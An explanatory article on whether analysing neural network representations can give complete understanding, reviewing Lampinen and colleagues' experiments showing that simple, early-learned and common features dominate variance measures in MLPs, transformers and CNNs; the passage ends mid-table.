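# Can analysing a neural network's representations give complete understanding of it? Representation biases and the limits of interpretability

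## What representations are, and what complete understanding would require

An artificial neural network is a computer program built from many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes the numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the output on. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them gradually, over many examples, until the network produces the right outputs. Anyone with access to the finished network can inspect every number inside it, but the numbers are not labelled with what they represent.

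Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a neural network represent. They feed the network inputs, record the activity of its units, look for patterns that track something meaningful, and infer from those patterns what the network is computing. Some do this out of scientific curiosity, others to judge whether a system is safe and reliable or to change how it behaves. Neuroscientists study brains in much the same way, though they have far less access to the connections between neurons.

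In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) question whether analysing representations will ever give complete understanding of a system. Their doubts rest on experiments by Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), reported in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. The networks in these experiments learned several things equally well but represented some of them much more strongly than others.

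### Features, computations and representations

Lampinen and colleagues define a *feature* as an abstract property of an input that matters for the task. Its value is a function f(I) of the input I. One example is whether a sentence contains the words "to be or not to be". Another is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first and third bits of a binary string, which is 1 when exactly one of those bits is 1.

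They use *computation* to mean the mapping from inputs to outputs, described in terms of features, and not the steps that produce it. A vision model computes shape and colour if it correctly outputs the shape and colour of objects, including in images outside its training data. Many people would use the word for the internal steps instead, which is one reason arguments in this area don't get resolved.

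The *computational role* of a feature is what it contributes to the output once the network has computed its value. Suppose a network has two outputs, one for whether a sentence contains the word "cake" and one for whether the sentence is grammatical. Detecting a word is much easier than judging grammar, but the two features have equivalent roles because each one sets a single output.

A *representation* is the pattern of activity that an input produces across the units of some part of the network. It is written φ(I) and is a list of numbers, one per unit, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. The *feature representation* is the portion of this pattern that one can predict from the feature's value. This definition doesn't require the network to use that portion. Many philosophers would want such a requirement, and the 2025 paper adopts one, counting activity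 as a representation if researchers can reliably decode the expected content from it and if intervening on it changes behaviour in the expected way. The 2024 paper leaves causality out of the definition to avoid having to verify it throughout training, and tests it separately in one network.

Computational role is probably the most disputable of these definitions. Judging grammar takes more computation than finding "cake", so one could reasonably argue that it has a different role in the network. Lampinen and colleagues concede that this depends on where one draws the boundary between what a system computes and how it does so, but they don't think moving the boundary would change their results. A related objection is that *representation bias*, meaning a systematic difference in how strongly a network represents features that does not match their computational roles, is the wrong name for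 something with real causes and consequences. They replied in 2025 that the name hardly matters, because researchers who use the common analyses will draw biased inferences either way.

### Variance explained

To measure how strongly a network represents a feature, Lampinen and colleagues use the *variance explained* by it. Across a set of inputs the representation varies, and the question is what share of that variation a linear regression can predict from the feature's value alone. First subtract the average representation, so that φ is centred on zero. Then find the weights W that best predict the representation from the feature:

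$$W_f^* = \arg\min_W \; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert W f(I) - \phi(I) \rVert^2$$

The variance explained is one minus the share left over:

$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert W_f^* f(I) - \phi(I) \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi(I) \rVert^2}$$

Here 𝔼 is the average over inputs and the double bars give the length of a vector. (The paper puts the ratio inside the average. The form above is the ordinary R² that it describes in words, and both versions give the same numbers in the example below.) A value of 1 means the feature determines the whole representation, and 0 means knowing the feature does not help predict it at all. The paper fits the weights on one set of inputs and scores them on another, so the value can be negative if the fit does not carry over. It also makes the features statistically independent, because otherwise the regression could credit the same variance to two features.

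The regression predicts activity from the feature, while decoding predicts the feature from activity. Decoding can be perfect even when the feature explains very little of the variance in activity. For example, suppose unit 1 takes the value +3 or −3 depending on an easy feature, and unit 2 takes +1 or −1 depending on a hard one. The features are independent, so the four combinations of values occur equally often.

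| Easy feature | Hard feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +3 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | +3 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −3 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −3 | −1 |

Each unit averages zero, and in every row the squared length of the representation is 9 + 1 = 10. Knowing the easy feature, one predicts unit 1 exactly and misses unit 2 by 1, so the leftover is 1 and the variance explained is 1 − 1/10, or 90%. Knowing the hard feature, one gets unit 2 exactly and misses unit 1 by 3. The leftover is 9 and the variance explained is 10%. (The +1/−1 coding of the features matters, because the formula has no intercept term. Coding them as 0 and 1 without adding one would halve both figures.)

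The sign of unit 1 gives the easy feature and the sign of unit 2 gives the hard feature, correctly in every case despite the 90–10 split in variance. This is a linear readout, the kind of last step that a classifying network typically performs. If unit 2 instead took the values +30 and −30, the hard feature would explain 900/909 of the variance, about 99%, but the signs, and therefore the answers, would not change.

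Size does sometimes matter. In the original version, a push of just over 1 on unit 2 flips the hard answer, while flipping the easy answer takes a push of just over 3 on unit 1. If the units were noisy, the hard feature would go wrong first. Variance is therefore related to robustness, but it is a poor guide to which features the network computes.

### The linking assumption and the standard methods

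Inferring a network's computation from its representations requires a premise that connects the two, which Lampinen and colleagues call a *linking assumption*. The most common one, which the 2025 paper singles out, is that the variance a signal explains is a good proxy for its importance. That assumption is false in the two-unit network, where the signals' variances differ by a factor of nine but their roles are the same.

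People still have a decent reason to assume that variance indicates importance. Much of the activity in a network has no bearing on its output. Lampinen and colleagues note that in a network with just two binary outputs, all but two dimensions of the last hidden layer must be irrelevant to behaviour. An analyst needs some way to separate the relevant activity from the rest, and variance is the obvious one. Lampinen and colleagues argue that ignoring variance altogether would introduce another large bias.

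Principal component analysis (PCA) orders directions by how much the representations vary along them, with each direction at right angles to the ones before it. Analysts usually keep or plot only the first few of these components. In the two-unit network, the first component is unit 1, and a plot of it shows two clusters and no trace of the hard feature.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems whose units do not correspond, such as a model and a brain. For each system, the analyst measures how similar the responses to each pair of inputs are and records the results in a table called a representational similarity matrix (RSM). The analyst then correlates the two tables. In the example, inputs that differ only in the hard feature are 2 apart and inputs that differ only in the easy feature are 6 apart, so the table mostly reflects the easy feature.

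A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rebuild the activations of the first from a few active entries in a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each entry will match one readable feature. SAEs assume that a network encodes each feature as a direction in activity space (the linear representation hypothesis), and that it represents more features than it has units by giving them slightly overlapping directions (superposition), which works as long as few are active at once. SAE training penalises squared error, so losing a signal of size 3 is penalised nine times as heavily as losing one of size 1. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that SAEs may neglect weak features for that reason.

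In causal intervention, researchers change a network's internal activity and observe the effect on its output, rather than inferring importance from variance. For example, moving unit 1 from +3 to −3 flips the easy answer and leaves the hard one unchanged. But researchers still have to choose what to change, and Lampinen and colleagues point out that the candidates generally come from PCA, regression or clustering.

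### Four grades of understanding

The 2025 paper distinguishes *some* understanding, which its authors think these analyses provide, from *complete* understanding, which they think may be harder to reach. The two-unit network can illustrate a useful, finer division.

1. Finding some real features. An analyst plots the activity, notices unit 1, and confirms by intervention that it drives the easy answer. That finding is true and stays true whatever else turns up.
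2. Predicting behaviour on familiar inputs. Suppose that in all the data at hand the two features happen to agree. Then the theory that both answers follow unit 1 predicts every output correctly, and it is wrong about half of the network. Only an input on which the features disagree would expose it.
3. Listing every feature that affects behaviour, along with the steps by which each one reaches the output. For the toy network this means finding both units and the separate readout from each.
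4. Showing that no further mechanism exists. With two units and four possible cases, anybody can do this by hand.

The order is rough, because a second program that imitates a network's answers might predict them very well even if no one has found any features inside the original.

From here on, a "complete" account is one that includes every internal feature and step that contributes to the system's behaviour. An account can be complete without anyone being able to show that it is. In practice, being complete and being shown to be complete are hard to separate, because a researcher who claims to have a complete account will be asked how she knows.

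That question is hard to answer in a large network. The activity might encode a feature in a nonlinear form that no standard decoder picks up, and Lampinen and colleagues remark that if ruling this out were easy, encryption would not work. Interventions can also mislead through *causal preemption*, in which a strong push on one feature overrides the contribution of another, so that the first looks like the whole mechanism. To find every form that a nonlinear feature takes, Lampinen and colleagues needed to know in advance which inputs the feature depended on. They knew this because they had built the task, but nobody has that knowledge for a brain.

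### From Marr's levels to the current question

The idea that a system must be understood in several ways is much older than deep learning. David Marr (1982), a vision scientist at MIT, argued that completely understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels. The top level covers what the device computes and why. The middle level covers how it represents its input and output, and which algorithm turns the input into the output. The bottom level is the physical machinery. An earlier working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976), had four levels.

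His example was a supermarket cash register. It performs addition because shoppers expect a bill to meet the conditions that define addition: buying nothing costs nothing, the total doesn't depend on the order of the goods or on whether they are split into two piles, and returning an item cancels its price. The register might use ordinary decimal digits and carry from right to left, and a child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm on entirely different hardware.

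Marr thought the levels were only loosely coupled, with a wide choice of representation for any given computation. He also saw that each representation makes some information harder to see. Decimal notation makes it easy to see whether a number is a power of 10 but hard to see whether it is a power of 2, and binary does the reverse. He urged "extreme caution" about inferring algorithms and representations from neural recordings, particularly before one knows what information the system needs to represent. For Marr, understanding a system "completely" meant having every kind of explanation of it, whereas here it means leaving nothing out. An account could cover all three levels and still miss a feature.

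Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the methods directly in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*. They applied standard neuroscience analyses to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, using a simulation accurate to each of its 3,510 transistors. They recorded the simulated chip while it started up three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Engineers know exactly how this chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check whether the results were correct.

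They had perfect data, and the analyses found plenty of structure. Removing transistors one at a time, they found 1,565 whose loss made no difference, 1,560 whose loss stopped all three games, and some whose loss stopped only one game. The transistors in this last group carry out simple functions, such as parts of an adder, that are not specific to any game, so it would be wrong to call one a *Donkey Kong* transistor. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen without being directly involved in setting it. A method related to PCA found components that matched the chip's clock and its read-write signal. Both signals are real, but finding them did little to explain how the chip fetches, decodes and executes an instruction.

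On the scale above, Jonas and Kording had found some real features and little more. They acknowledge that the comparison has limits, since a brain is not a processor, they used the methods naively, and start-up exercises only a narrow range of what the chip can do. Their main problem, more than variance, was that they had no way to work out the chip's organisation from many true observations, even though they had a record of every transistor and could intervene on any of them.

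Work on trained networks showed the narrower problem, that the strength of a signal can mislead. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Hermann and Lampinen used RSA to compare small networks. A network trained to report both an easy and a hard feature closely resembled one trained on the easy feature alone. They warned researchers to interpret such comparisons with care for any model or brain that handles several tasks. However, much of the study concerned features that competed to predict a single label, and a network may represent a competing feature weakly because it has little use for it.

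In 2024, Lampinen and colleagues removed the competition between features by giving each feature its own output and making the features independent. They generally trained the networks to above 95% accuracy on unseen data for each feature. In such a network, no feature can stand in for another, and a weak representation can't be explained by the network having little use for the feature. The 2025 paper presents these results to neuroscientists and adds encrypted computation as an extreme case. It treats representational analysis as useful, since the strong features it uncovers do drive behaviour, but raises the concern that the analysis overlooks weak ones.

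## Experiments with small networks: simple, early and common features are represented more strongly

The simplest networks that Lampinen and colleagues trained in 2024 were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. Each network took a list of bits and gave two yes-or-no answers, one that depended on a single bit and one that depended on a combination of four. Because the task is so small, researchers can see fairly precisely how two features with the same role end up with very different shares of a network's activity, and can explain much of the difference.

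### The task

The input I is a string of 32 bits. Write A for the bit that the easy feature depends on, and W, X, Y and Z for the four bits that the hard feature depends on. The remaining 27 bits are random noise, which the network has to learn to ignore. The two features are

$$f_{\text{easy}}(I) = A \qquad\qquad f_{\text{hard}}(I) = (W + X + Y + Z) \bmod 2$$

The hard feature is 1 when an odd number of its four bits are 1. Knowing three of the bits gives only a 50% chance of guessing the feature correctly, because the last bit can flip the answer, so the network gets no benefit until it combines all four. Lampinen and colleagues add that the hard feature takes a larger network at minimum to compute, and more training steps and data to learn.

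(Their descriptions of the input don't quite agree. The main text has 32 inputs and a one-bit easy feature, while the appendix has 64 inputs, with the easy feature copied across four of them to match the number that the hard feature uses. This shouldn't matter much, since they also compared the two versions and found that copying widened the gap only slightly.)

The networks had four hidden layers, of 256, 128, 64 and 64 units. Lampinen and colleagues trained them on 4,096 examples by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They then measured activity in the penultimate layer, which is the last hidden layer.

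As in the other experiments, the two features have separate outputs and are statistically independent, which helps to equalise their computational roles. Here each feature also equals 1 in half of the examples, and both outputs are binary classifications read out linearly from the penultimate layer. Any difference in difficulty therefore lies in the earlier layers, which compute the features from the input bits.

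### Equal accuracy, unequal variance

By the end of training, the networks answered both questions perfectly on inputs they had never seen, averaged over 10 runs from different random starting weights. The training error was also approaching zero for both features. But Lampinen and colleagues report that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the penultimate layer and the hard feature only around 5%. Neither feature's value explains the remaining 40% or so, though some of this activity is related to the hard feature in a less obvious way.

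Even before training, when the network's weights were random, Lampinen and colleagues could read the easy feature from the penultimate layer with at least 98% accuracy. Random layers scramble their inputs without destroying them, so a feature that is itself an input tends to survive. Once training began, accuracy on the easy feature reached its ceiling almost immediately, while the hard feature took far longer.

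Surprisingly, the easy feature's variance kept growing long after the network had mastered it, rather than levelling off while the hard feature gradually caught up. It grew especially strongly while accuracy on the hard feature was improving fastest, so learning the hard feature made the easy one more dominant. The growth was absolute, because Lampinen and colleagues divided every measurement by the total variance at the end of training, which kept the scale fixed.

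Hermann and Lampinen (2020) saw the reverse when the two features both predicted a single label. The easy feature was the less reliable predictor, and as the network learned the hard one, it used the easy feature less and the easy feature could be decoded less accurately. Giving each feature its own output seems to change this, so that learning the hard feature strengthens the representation of the easy one instead of weakening it.

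Lampinen and colleagues tracked all 64 penultimate units through one training run, which gives some idea of where the extra variance comes from. The units that ended up with the most signal about the hard feature had started with the most signal about the easy feature, and their easy signal grew as the network learned the hard feature. A few units that initially carried at least as much signal about the hard feature's bits as about the easy feature instead became more selective for the hard inputs. Many units also carried signals about other inputs, and these grew too. Since this is a single run, the details may not be typical.

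Even the units that carry the hard feature tend to vary more with the easy one. A researcher who recorded from single units and labelled each by the feature that drives it most would therefore assign most of the units that carry the hard feature to the easy one.

Lampinen and colleagues also found that the networks represent harder features more sparsely, with fewer units contributing to the readout. To measure this, they rescaled every unit to have the same variance and fitted a decoder to predict each feature from them. They then scored how unevenly the decoder spread its weights, from 0 for an even spread towards 1 when a single unit dominates. Harder features scored higher, even when the network had learned them first.

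That score should be treated with some caution because it passes the sizes of the weights through a softmax function, so scaling up unequal weights raises the score even when their proportions stay the same. With two units, weights of 1 and 2 give a sparsity of about 0.16, while weights of 2 and 4 give about 0.47. A weakly represented feature tends to need larger decoding weights, so its score could rise even if the same number of units carried it. The unit-by-unit results are still consistent with the score, since only a subset of the units that favoured the easy feature acquired any signal about the hard one.

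### Which feature came first

The easy feature is both simpler and learned earlier, and either could explain its larger share. To separate these two possible causes, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on both features at once, some on the easy feature until it was fully learned before adding the hard one, and some the other way round.

Training the easy feature first changed very little, as expected, since the network learns it first anyway. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still explained more variance in the end. The hard feature explained more at first, when it was the only one the network had learned, but the easy feature quickly overtook it after Lampinen and colleagues added the easy task.

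The order in which a network learns the two tasks therefore affects its internal activity, even when no test of behaviour would detect a difference. Three networks can give the same answers on the same inputs and still differ internally because they learned the tasks in different orders. But order can't be the whole explanation, because the easy feature was represented more strongly even when it was learned second. Why gradient descent learns simple features first is a separate question with its own mathematical literature.

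Difficulty also affects the path that a network's representations take during training. *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation* (2026) describes small MLPs whose targets depended on different numbers of independently varying factors. When the target combined more factors, the representations took a less direct path, even when networks at the same level of performance were compared. All of the networks exceeded 95.7% test accuracy on average. The result doesn't measure how a finished network divides its variance between features, but it fits the idea that learning a complex target requires more building and rebuilding of intermediate features.

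### Two ways to build XOR

The rest of the explanation is that a network can represent a nonlinear feature in several non-equivalent ways. The XOR of two bits is the smallest example. Applying a threshold to a single weighted sum of the bits cannot compute it, so a network needs an intermediate step.

Lampinen and colleagues give two ways to do it with AND and OR:

$$\text{XOR}(X,Y) = \text{AND}\big(\text{OR}(X,Y),\ \text{NOT AND}(X,Y)\big)$$

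$$\text{XOR}(X,Y) = \text{OR}\big(\text{AND}(X,\text{NOT }Y),\ \text{AND}(\text{NOT }X,Y)\big)$$

The top formula checks that at least one bit is on and that they are not both on. The bottom one looks for each of the two acceptable cases separately. Each can be built as a network with two hidden units:

| X | Y | XOR | OR unit | AND unit | "X only" unit | "Y only" unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
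| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The OR/AND network gets its answer by subtracting the AND unit from the OR unit, while the network with the "only" units adds those units together. Both networks give the right answer in all four cases.

But the hidden activity is quite different. In the OR/AND network, the inputs 01 and 10 produce the same pattern, (1, 0), so the hidden layer doesn't record which bit was on. In the other network, 00 and 11 produce the same pattern, (0, 0), so the hidden layer doesn't record whether both bits were on or both were off. Each representation lacks information that the other contains, so no formula, however complicated, can convert one into the other. With an easy linear feature, by contrast, a network might copy the bit A, invert it or multiply it by 10, but scaling and shifting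 can convert any of these into the others.

Hermann and Lampinen used the same pair of networks to show how misleading comparisons can be. RSA gave a negative correlation between the two, even though they compute an identical function. With Euclidean distances, the correlation is about −0.79. They suspect that large networks contain partial versions of both solutions, which would explain why comparisons of real networks give positive correlations, but lower ones than for simple features.

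The example also shows why a nonlinear feature explains so little variance. In the OR/AND network, the average activity over the four inputs is (3/4, 1/4), and the average squared distance from that point is 3/8. If we know only the value of XOR, the best prediction of the activity is (1/2, 1/2) when XOR is 0 and (1, 0) when it is 1. Each prediction lies at a squared distance of 1/8 from the overall average, so XOR explains 1/8 divided by 3/8, or one third, of the variance. XOR also explains one third of the variance in the other network. Although both networks compute only XOR, the other two thirds of the variation in their hidden units reflects differences between inputs that have the same XOR value.

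Lampinen and colleagues point out that a natural way to find whether the sum of four bits is odd is to start by computing the sum, which runs from 0 to 4. Over the 16 possible inputs, the average sum is 2 both when the sum is odd and when it is even. The hard feature, whether the sum is odd, would therefore explain none of the variance in a unit that holds the sum, even if the network relied on that unit to get the answer.

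Networks in a more recent experiment also spread a nonlinear rule over more dimensions. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026) uses a measure called the participation ratio, which is roughly the number of independent directions that share the variance. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal components, the participation ratio is

$$\text{PR} = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

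This measure equals 1 if all the variation lies along one line. It equals 1.8 for each of the two XOR networks in the table. In the experiment, networks first trained on a rule that depends on one dimension of the input averaged 1.09, whereas networks first trained on XOR averaged 2.93. The networks first trained on the one-dimensional rule were then slightly worse at learning the exceptions in a later task, with 70.8% accuracy against 73.8%. The experiment compared networks that learned different rules, while Lampinen and colleagues compared features inside one network, but it supports the claim that computing XOR leaves activity spread more widely than computing a linear feature does.

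### Counting every form of the hard feature

If the hard feature's activity is scattered over many patterns, a fair measurement should count all of them. To do this, Lampinen and colleagues replaced the feature's single value in the regression with the full state of its inputs. The four input bits have 16 possible settings, so the regression predicts activity from a list of 16 entries, in which the entry for the current setting is 1 and the rest are 0.

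Any function of the four bits, such as their sum, the XOR of two of them or the OR of three, is a weighted sum of these 16 entries. The regression can therefore capture every intermediate step that uses only those bits. In the two-bit example above, it would explain 100% of the variance in both networks, up from one third. The easy feature can be used as it is, because its value already distinguishes its only two settings.

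Lampinen and colleagues combined this measurement with the change in training order, for hard features ranging from a simple AND of some inputs to more complicated functions.

| | Counting the hard feature's value only | Counting all patterns of its inputs |
|---|---|---|
| **Both features trained together** | Easy feature far ahead | Easy feature still well ahead |
| **Hard feature trained first** | Easy feature ahead by less | Gap gone, with a slight lead for the hard feature in some cases |

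The gap disappears only when both changes are made together. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that easy features dominate partly because networks learn them earlier and partly because there are more ways to represent a hard feature.

This seems right, but the measurement in the right-hand column can overstate how strongly the network represents the hard feature. It counts any activity that depends on the feature's four bits, whether or not the output uses it. Before training, when the network can't compute the hard feature at all, the 16 patterns of these bits already explain more variance than the easy feature does. Closing the gap therefore shows that the network has as much activity about the hard feature's inputs as about the easy feature, but some of that activity may have no effect on the output. The measurement can also understate the hard feature, because the regression misses any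 activity in which the four bits are mixed with noise inputs. It is hard to say which error is larger.

Closing the gap required knowing the relevant bits in advance and controlling the order of training. Lampinen and colleagues don't expect either to be practical for a language model or a brain.

### More features at once

Real networks compute many more than two features, so Lampinen and colleagues also trained MLPs on 128 datasets, each with four features drawn at random from five types of varying difficulty.

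Adding linear features reduced the variance explained by the other features. Adding hard features increased the variance explained by simpler ones, as in the two-feature curves. Adding features of intermediate difficulty, such as XOR, increased the variance explained by simpler features and reduced it for features that were equally or more complex.

The datasets were small, and the networks generalised reliably on the hardest feature only if the other three were linear. In the other mixtures, a low share of variance for that feature is weaker evidence of bias, because it might partly mean that the network hadn't learned the feature properly. The two-feature design avoids this ambiguity. Still, the interactions make it harder to correct for the bias with a fixed adjustment, since the share that a feature gets depends on what else the network has learned.

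### Common and rare features

In the experiments so far, each feature was present in half of the examples, unlike in natural data. To test whether frequency matters, Lampinen and colleagues trained MLPs on two linear features and two odd-or-even features. One feature of each kind had the value 1 in 50% of the examples, and the other in only 10%. They used a larger training set than before, with 32,768 examples, and averaged the results over 32 runs.

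The rare features explained less variance than common features of the same difficulty. Accuracy was again perfect for all four features, with very low error, so the answers alone would give no reason to suspect a difference. The proposed explanation is that a common feature in effect gets more weight updates, so the network learns it earlier. If so, frequency affects representations by changing the order in which the network learns features.

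Some of the gap, however, follows from arithmetic. Suppose that turning a feature on shifts the network's activity by a distance d, and that the feature is on in a fraction p of the inputs. The variance it contributes is

$$p(1-p)\,d^2$$

For a feature that is on half of the time, p(1 − p) is 0.25, and for one that is on a tenth of the time it is 0.09. So if the network shifted its activity by the same distance for both, the rare feature would contribute only 36% as much variance, because it is off most of the time.

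If d is the same for both features, the network has in a sense represented them equally, and the bias comes from the measure. If d is smaller for the rare feature, the network has represented it more weakly, as the learning-order explanation predicts. Comparing the distances directly would show which is the case. Either way, rare features will be easy to miss for an analyst who relies on variance, and they are often the ones people worry about.

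### Depth, width, optimisers and dropout

Lampinen and colleagues varied most of the design choices in an MLP to check whether their results were specific to one small architecture. The gap between how strongly the easy and hard features were represented was larger in deeper networks. Changing the width of the layers made little difference, as did adding residual connections, which let a layer's input skip past it and rejoin further on. Changing the function that each unit applies to its summed input from a leaky rectifier to tanh shrank the gap slightly, and starting from smaller random weights widened it somewhat.

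The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, also made little difference at first. Every optimiser they tried produced a large gap in favour of the easy feature. Then they added dropout, a common technique that switches off random units at each training step so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them.

With dropout, the bias towards the easy feature depended on the optimiser. Under SGD and the related method AdaGrad, the easy feature was still represented more strongly at every dropout rate at which the networks could learn the task. Under Adam, a widely used optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, the final networks were slightly biased towards the *hard* feature at moderate dropout rates. With most of the other optimisers, the bias towards the easy feature also disappeared or reversed at moderate or high rates.

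The reversal appeared only at convergence, when further training changed little. Earlier, when the networks were already 90–95% accurate on the hard feature, the easy feature dominated under every optimiser. Lampinen and colleagues argue that the earlier stage is the better guide to practice, because large models learn complicated tasks and developers usually stop training them well before full convergence. They also found that dropout had less influence on the biases of transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Their argument is reasonable, but it extrapolates from toy networks, and they say that larger models might have qualitatively different biases.

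In 2025, Lampinen and colleagues wrote that the biases generally persist across optimisers and under dropout. For MLPs, this is slightly stronger than the detailed results support, because the fully trained Adam networks with dropout are an exception, and they are no less accurate. Gradient descent can therefore find a solution in which the hard feature has the larger share. The preference for easy features is a strong tendency of training, but a network can compute both features without it.

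### Real differences or biases?

These causes are relevant to an objection that Lampinen and colleagues raise themselves, that "bias" is the wrong word for the result because it suggests a distortion of something that should have been even.

The XOR arithmetic supports this objection to some extent. To compute XOR, a network has to represent distinctions that the final answer ignores, so it would be unreasonable to expect the answer to account for as much of the variance in its activity as a copied bit does. A complex feature's low share of variance may accurately reflect how much intermediate work goes into computing it.

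The variance also affects later learning. Lampinen and colleagues fitted new classifiers on the representations of several trained MLPs, using labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were poor predictors, the classifiers relied on them about equally. As both became more reliable, the classifiers relied increasingly on the easy one. The original networks had learned both features perfectly, so the preference came from how they represented them. Anyone building on a network's representations therefore has good reason to care about variance, whatever its relation to the original task.

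They answer the objection by saying that researchers will draw biased inferences whatever the cause is called. This is sound, but it is also a concession, because it places the bias in the analyst's method rather than in the network.

The training-order experiment is perhaps a better defence of the original word. A network that learned the hard feature first and a network that learned both features together compute the same features with the same accuracy, but represent them in different proportions. Because the features are identical in both networks, this difference comes from how the networks were trained.

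## Experiments with transformers and image models: position, number of output values and architecture

Few current systems are multilayer perceptrons. Lampinen and colleagues also trained two other kinds of network on tasks with several independent answers: transformers, which process sequences of words or characters, and convolutional neural networks (CNNs), common image models that apply the same small filters across a whole picture. Both again represented some features much more strongly than others, but the strongest feature was not always the simplest or the first learned.

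### Letter sequences and output position

The transformers had a four-layer encoder, which processed the whole input, and a four-layer decoder, which then produced the answers one at a time. Each input was a string of 40 letters from A to I, in eight blocks of five, and the model had to give a yes-or-no answer about each block.

Four of the answers depended on whether the block began with an exact target string of one to four letters, such as A, B, C. Three depended on whether all but one of the target's letters matched, for targets of two to four letters. The last depended on whether the number of matching letters was odd, much like the hard feature in the earlier experiments. Lampinen and colleagues created 128 such datasets and randomly ordered the answers in each, so that position and difficulty would not be correlated.

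In the decoder, they measured activity just before the model gave the relevant answer. Simpler features generally explained more variance, as in the multilayer perceptrons, and so did features that came earlier in the output. Moving an answer from last place to first doesn't change which answer is correct, so the variance fairly clearly depends on something other than what the model computes.

These shares are harder to interpret in the decoder than in the multilayer perceptrons, where all the features' shares came from the same activity and therefore from the same total variance. In the decoder, each answer has its own position, with its own activity and total variance, so a late answer could have a small share because its signal is weak or because there is more unrelated activity around it. The second explanation is plausible, since a decoder normally receives the answers it has already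 given, and by the eighth position there are seven of them. Comparing the absolute sizes of the signals would help to separate the two explanations.

Output position had little effect in the encoder. None of the features explained much variance there, and some of the fits did not carry over to new inputs at all. This may be because the measurement pooled the activity for all 40 letters, most of which are irrelevant to any one answer. Simpler features still explained more variance than complex ones, but features that involved more letters also explained more than those that involved fewer.

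In another experiment, Lampinen and colleagues trained the transformers on one feature at a time. The order of training seemed to matter less in the last decoder layer than in the multilayer perceptrons. In the encoder, the ranking of the features hardly changed once the model had learned the first few, possibly because its activity was already good enough for the rest. In the decoder, each new feature disrupted the earlier ones. A feature's variance also tended to grow before training on it began, probably because a transformer uses the same weights at every position.

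### Brackets and English-like sentences

The next task used strings from Dyck languages, which consist of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket and nesting up to 10 levels deep. The models had to report five features of each string: the type of the first bracket, the type of the first bracket at the deepest level, the maximum depth, the number of outermost pairs and the maximum branching. For example, the string ([]{}) has a maximum depth of 2, one outermost pair and two branches inside it.

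In the decoder, the type of the first bracket, a simple feature, explained substantially more variance than any feature that depended on the structure. In the encoder, maximum depth, a structural feature, explained the most variance. An analyst's conclusion about the same trained model would therefore depend on which part she recorded.

The models did not learn all five features perfectly, so a feature's low share of the variance might partly reflect incomplete learning. Lampinen and colleagues found no clear relationship between a feature's accuracy and its variance across 32 runs, but accuracy varied so little that they could have missed one. They also had to control for string length, which correlated with several of the features.

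They then used a simple grammar to generate English sentences, some with nested clauses and some with successive ones. The models had to output the type of structure, the tense, whether the sentence was positive, neutral or negative, and the identity of particular nouns and whether they were singular or plural. Sentence structure dominated the encoder, as nesting depth had in the bracket task.

In the decoder, the identities of the nouns were by far the strongest features. Whether a noun was singular or plural explained much less variance, and the three-valued positive/neutral/negative feature explained more than tense, which had two values. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the variance a feature explains near the output may depend strongly on how many values it can take. They find this reasonable in retrospect, because each possible value has its own output score.

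Some of the effect follows from geometry. Suppose a feature has k equally common values, and that the activity patterns for any two of them are a distance D apart. The variance that the feature contributes is then

$$V_k = \frac{k-1}{2k}\,D^2$$

This gives 0.25D² for two values, 0.33D² for three and 0.45D² for ten, and it never reaches 0.5D². At equal spacing, adding values to a two-valued feature therefore less than doubles its contribution. If the noun identities contribute more than twice as much as a two-valued feature, their patterns must also be further apart.

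It is debatable whether this should count as a bias. Picking one noun out of many conveys more information than choosing between singular and plural, so the two features have equal roles only in that each determines one answer.

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, found a similar pattern in small networks trained on an artificial language. The next word depended on which of 60 words came before it, that word's grammatical class (one of four), the combination of the two, and the context. They varied the strength of word identity and of class over the same range, but word identity still took up more of the representation than class or the combination at every network width. They had also given word identity eight dimensions and class only four, so the number of values is not the only possible explanation.

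Their networks also represented a feature that the correct output did not require. In some of the languages, word and class contributed separately and their combination added nothing. Nonlinear networks still developed activity specific to the combination, which was detectable in 45% of runs at the widest layer, compared with the 5% expected by chance. This activity made up a median of only about 0.6% of the total decomposed.

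### Colour and shape

For the image experiments, Lampinen and colleagues generated pictures of single objects in ten colours, ten textures and ten shapes. They trained plain CNNs and ResNets, which are CNNs with residual connections, to report all three properties. Both types of network learned shape last. They learned colour most easily, as one might expect, since any single pixel of the object reveals it.

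The plain CNNs represented colour most strongly, which fits the pattern so far, but the ResNets represented shape most strongly. In both architectures, the bias was large at the final pooling layer, where the network combines information from across the image, and smaller in the layer just before the output.

The researchers then used images of three objects. The networks had to output the properties of one object and whether the other two matched in colour, texture and shape. Each answer had two possible values. Both kinds of network now represented the basic properties more strongly than the relations, and colour and texture more strongly than shape. These biases were very weak by the layer before the output.

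The ResNets' preference for shape had therefore disappeared. To find out why, the researchers changed the original task in steps.

| Image | Values per property | Most strongly represented in ResNets |
|---|---|---|
| One object | Ten | Shape |
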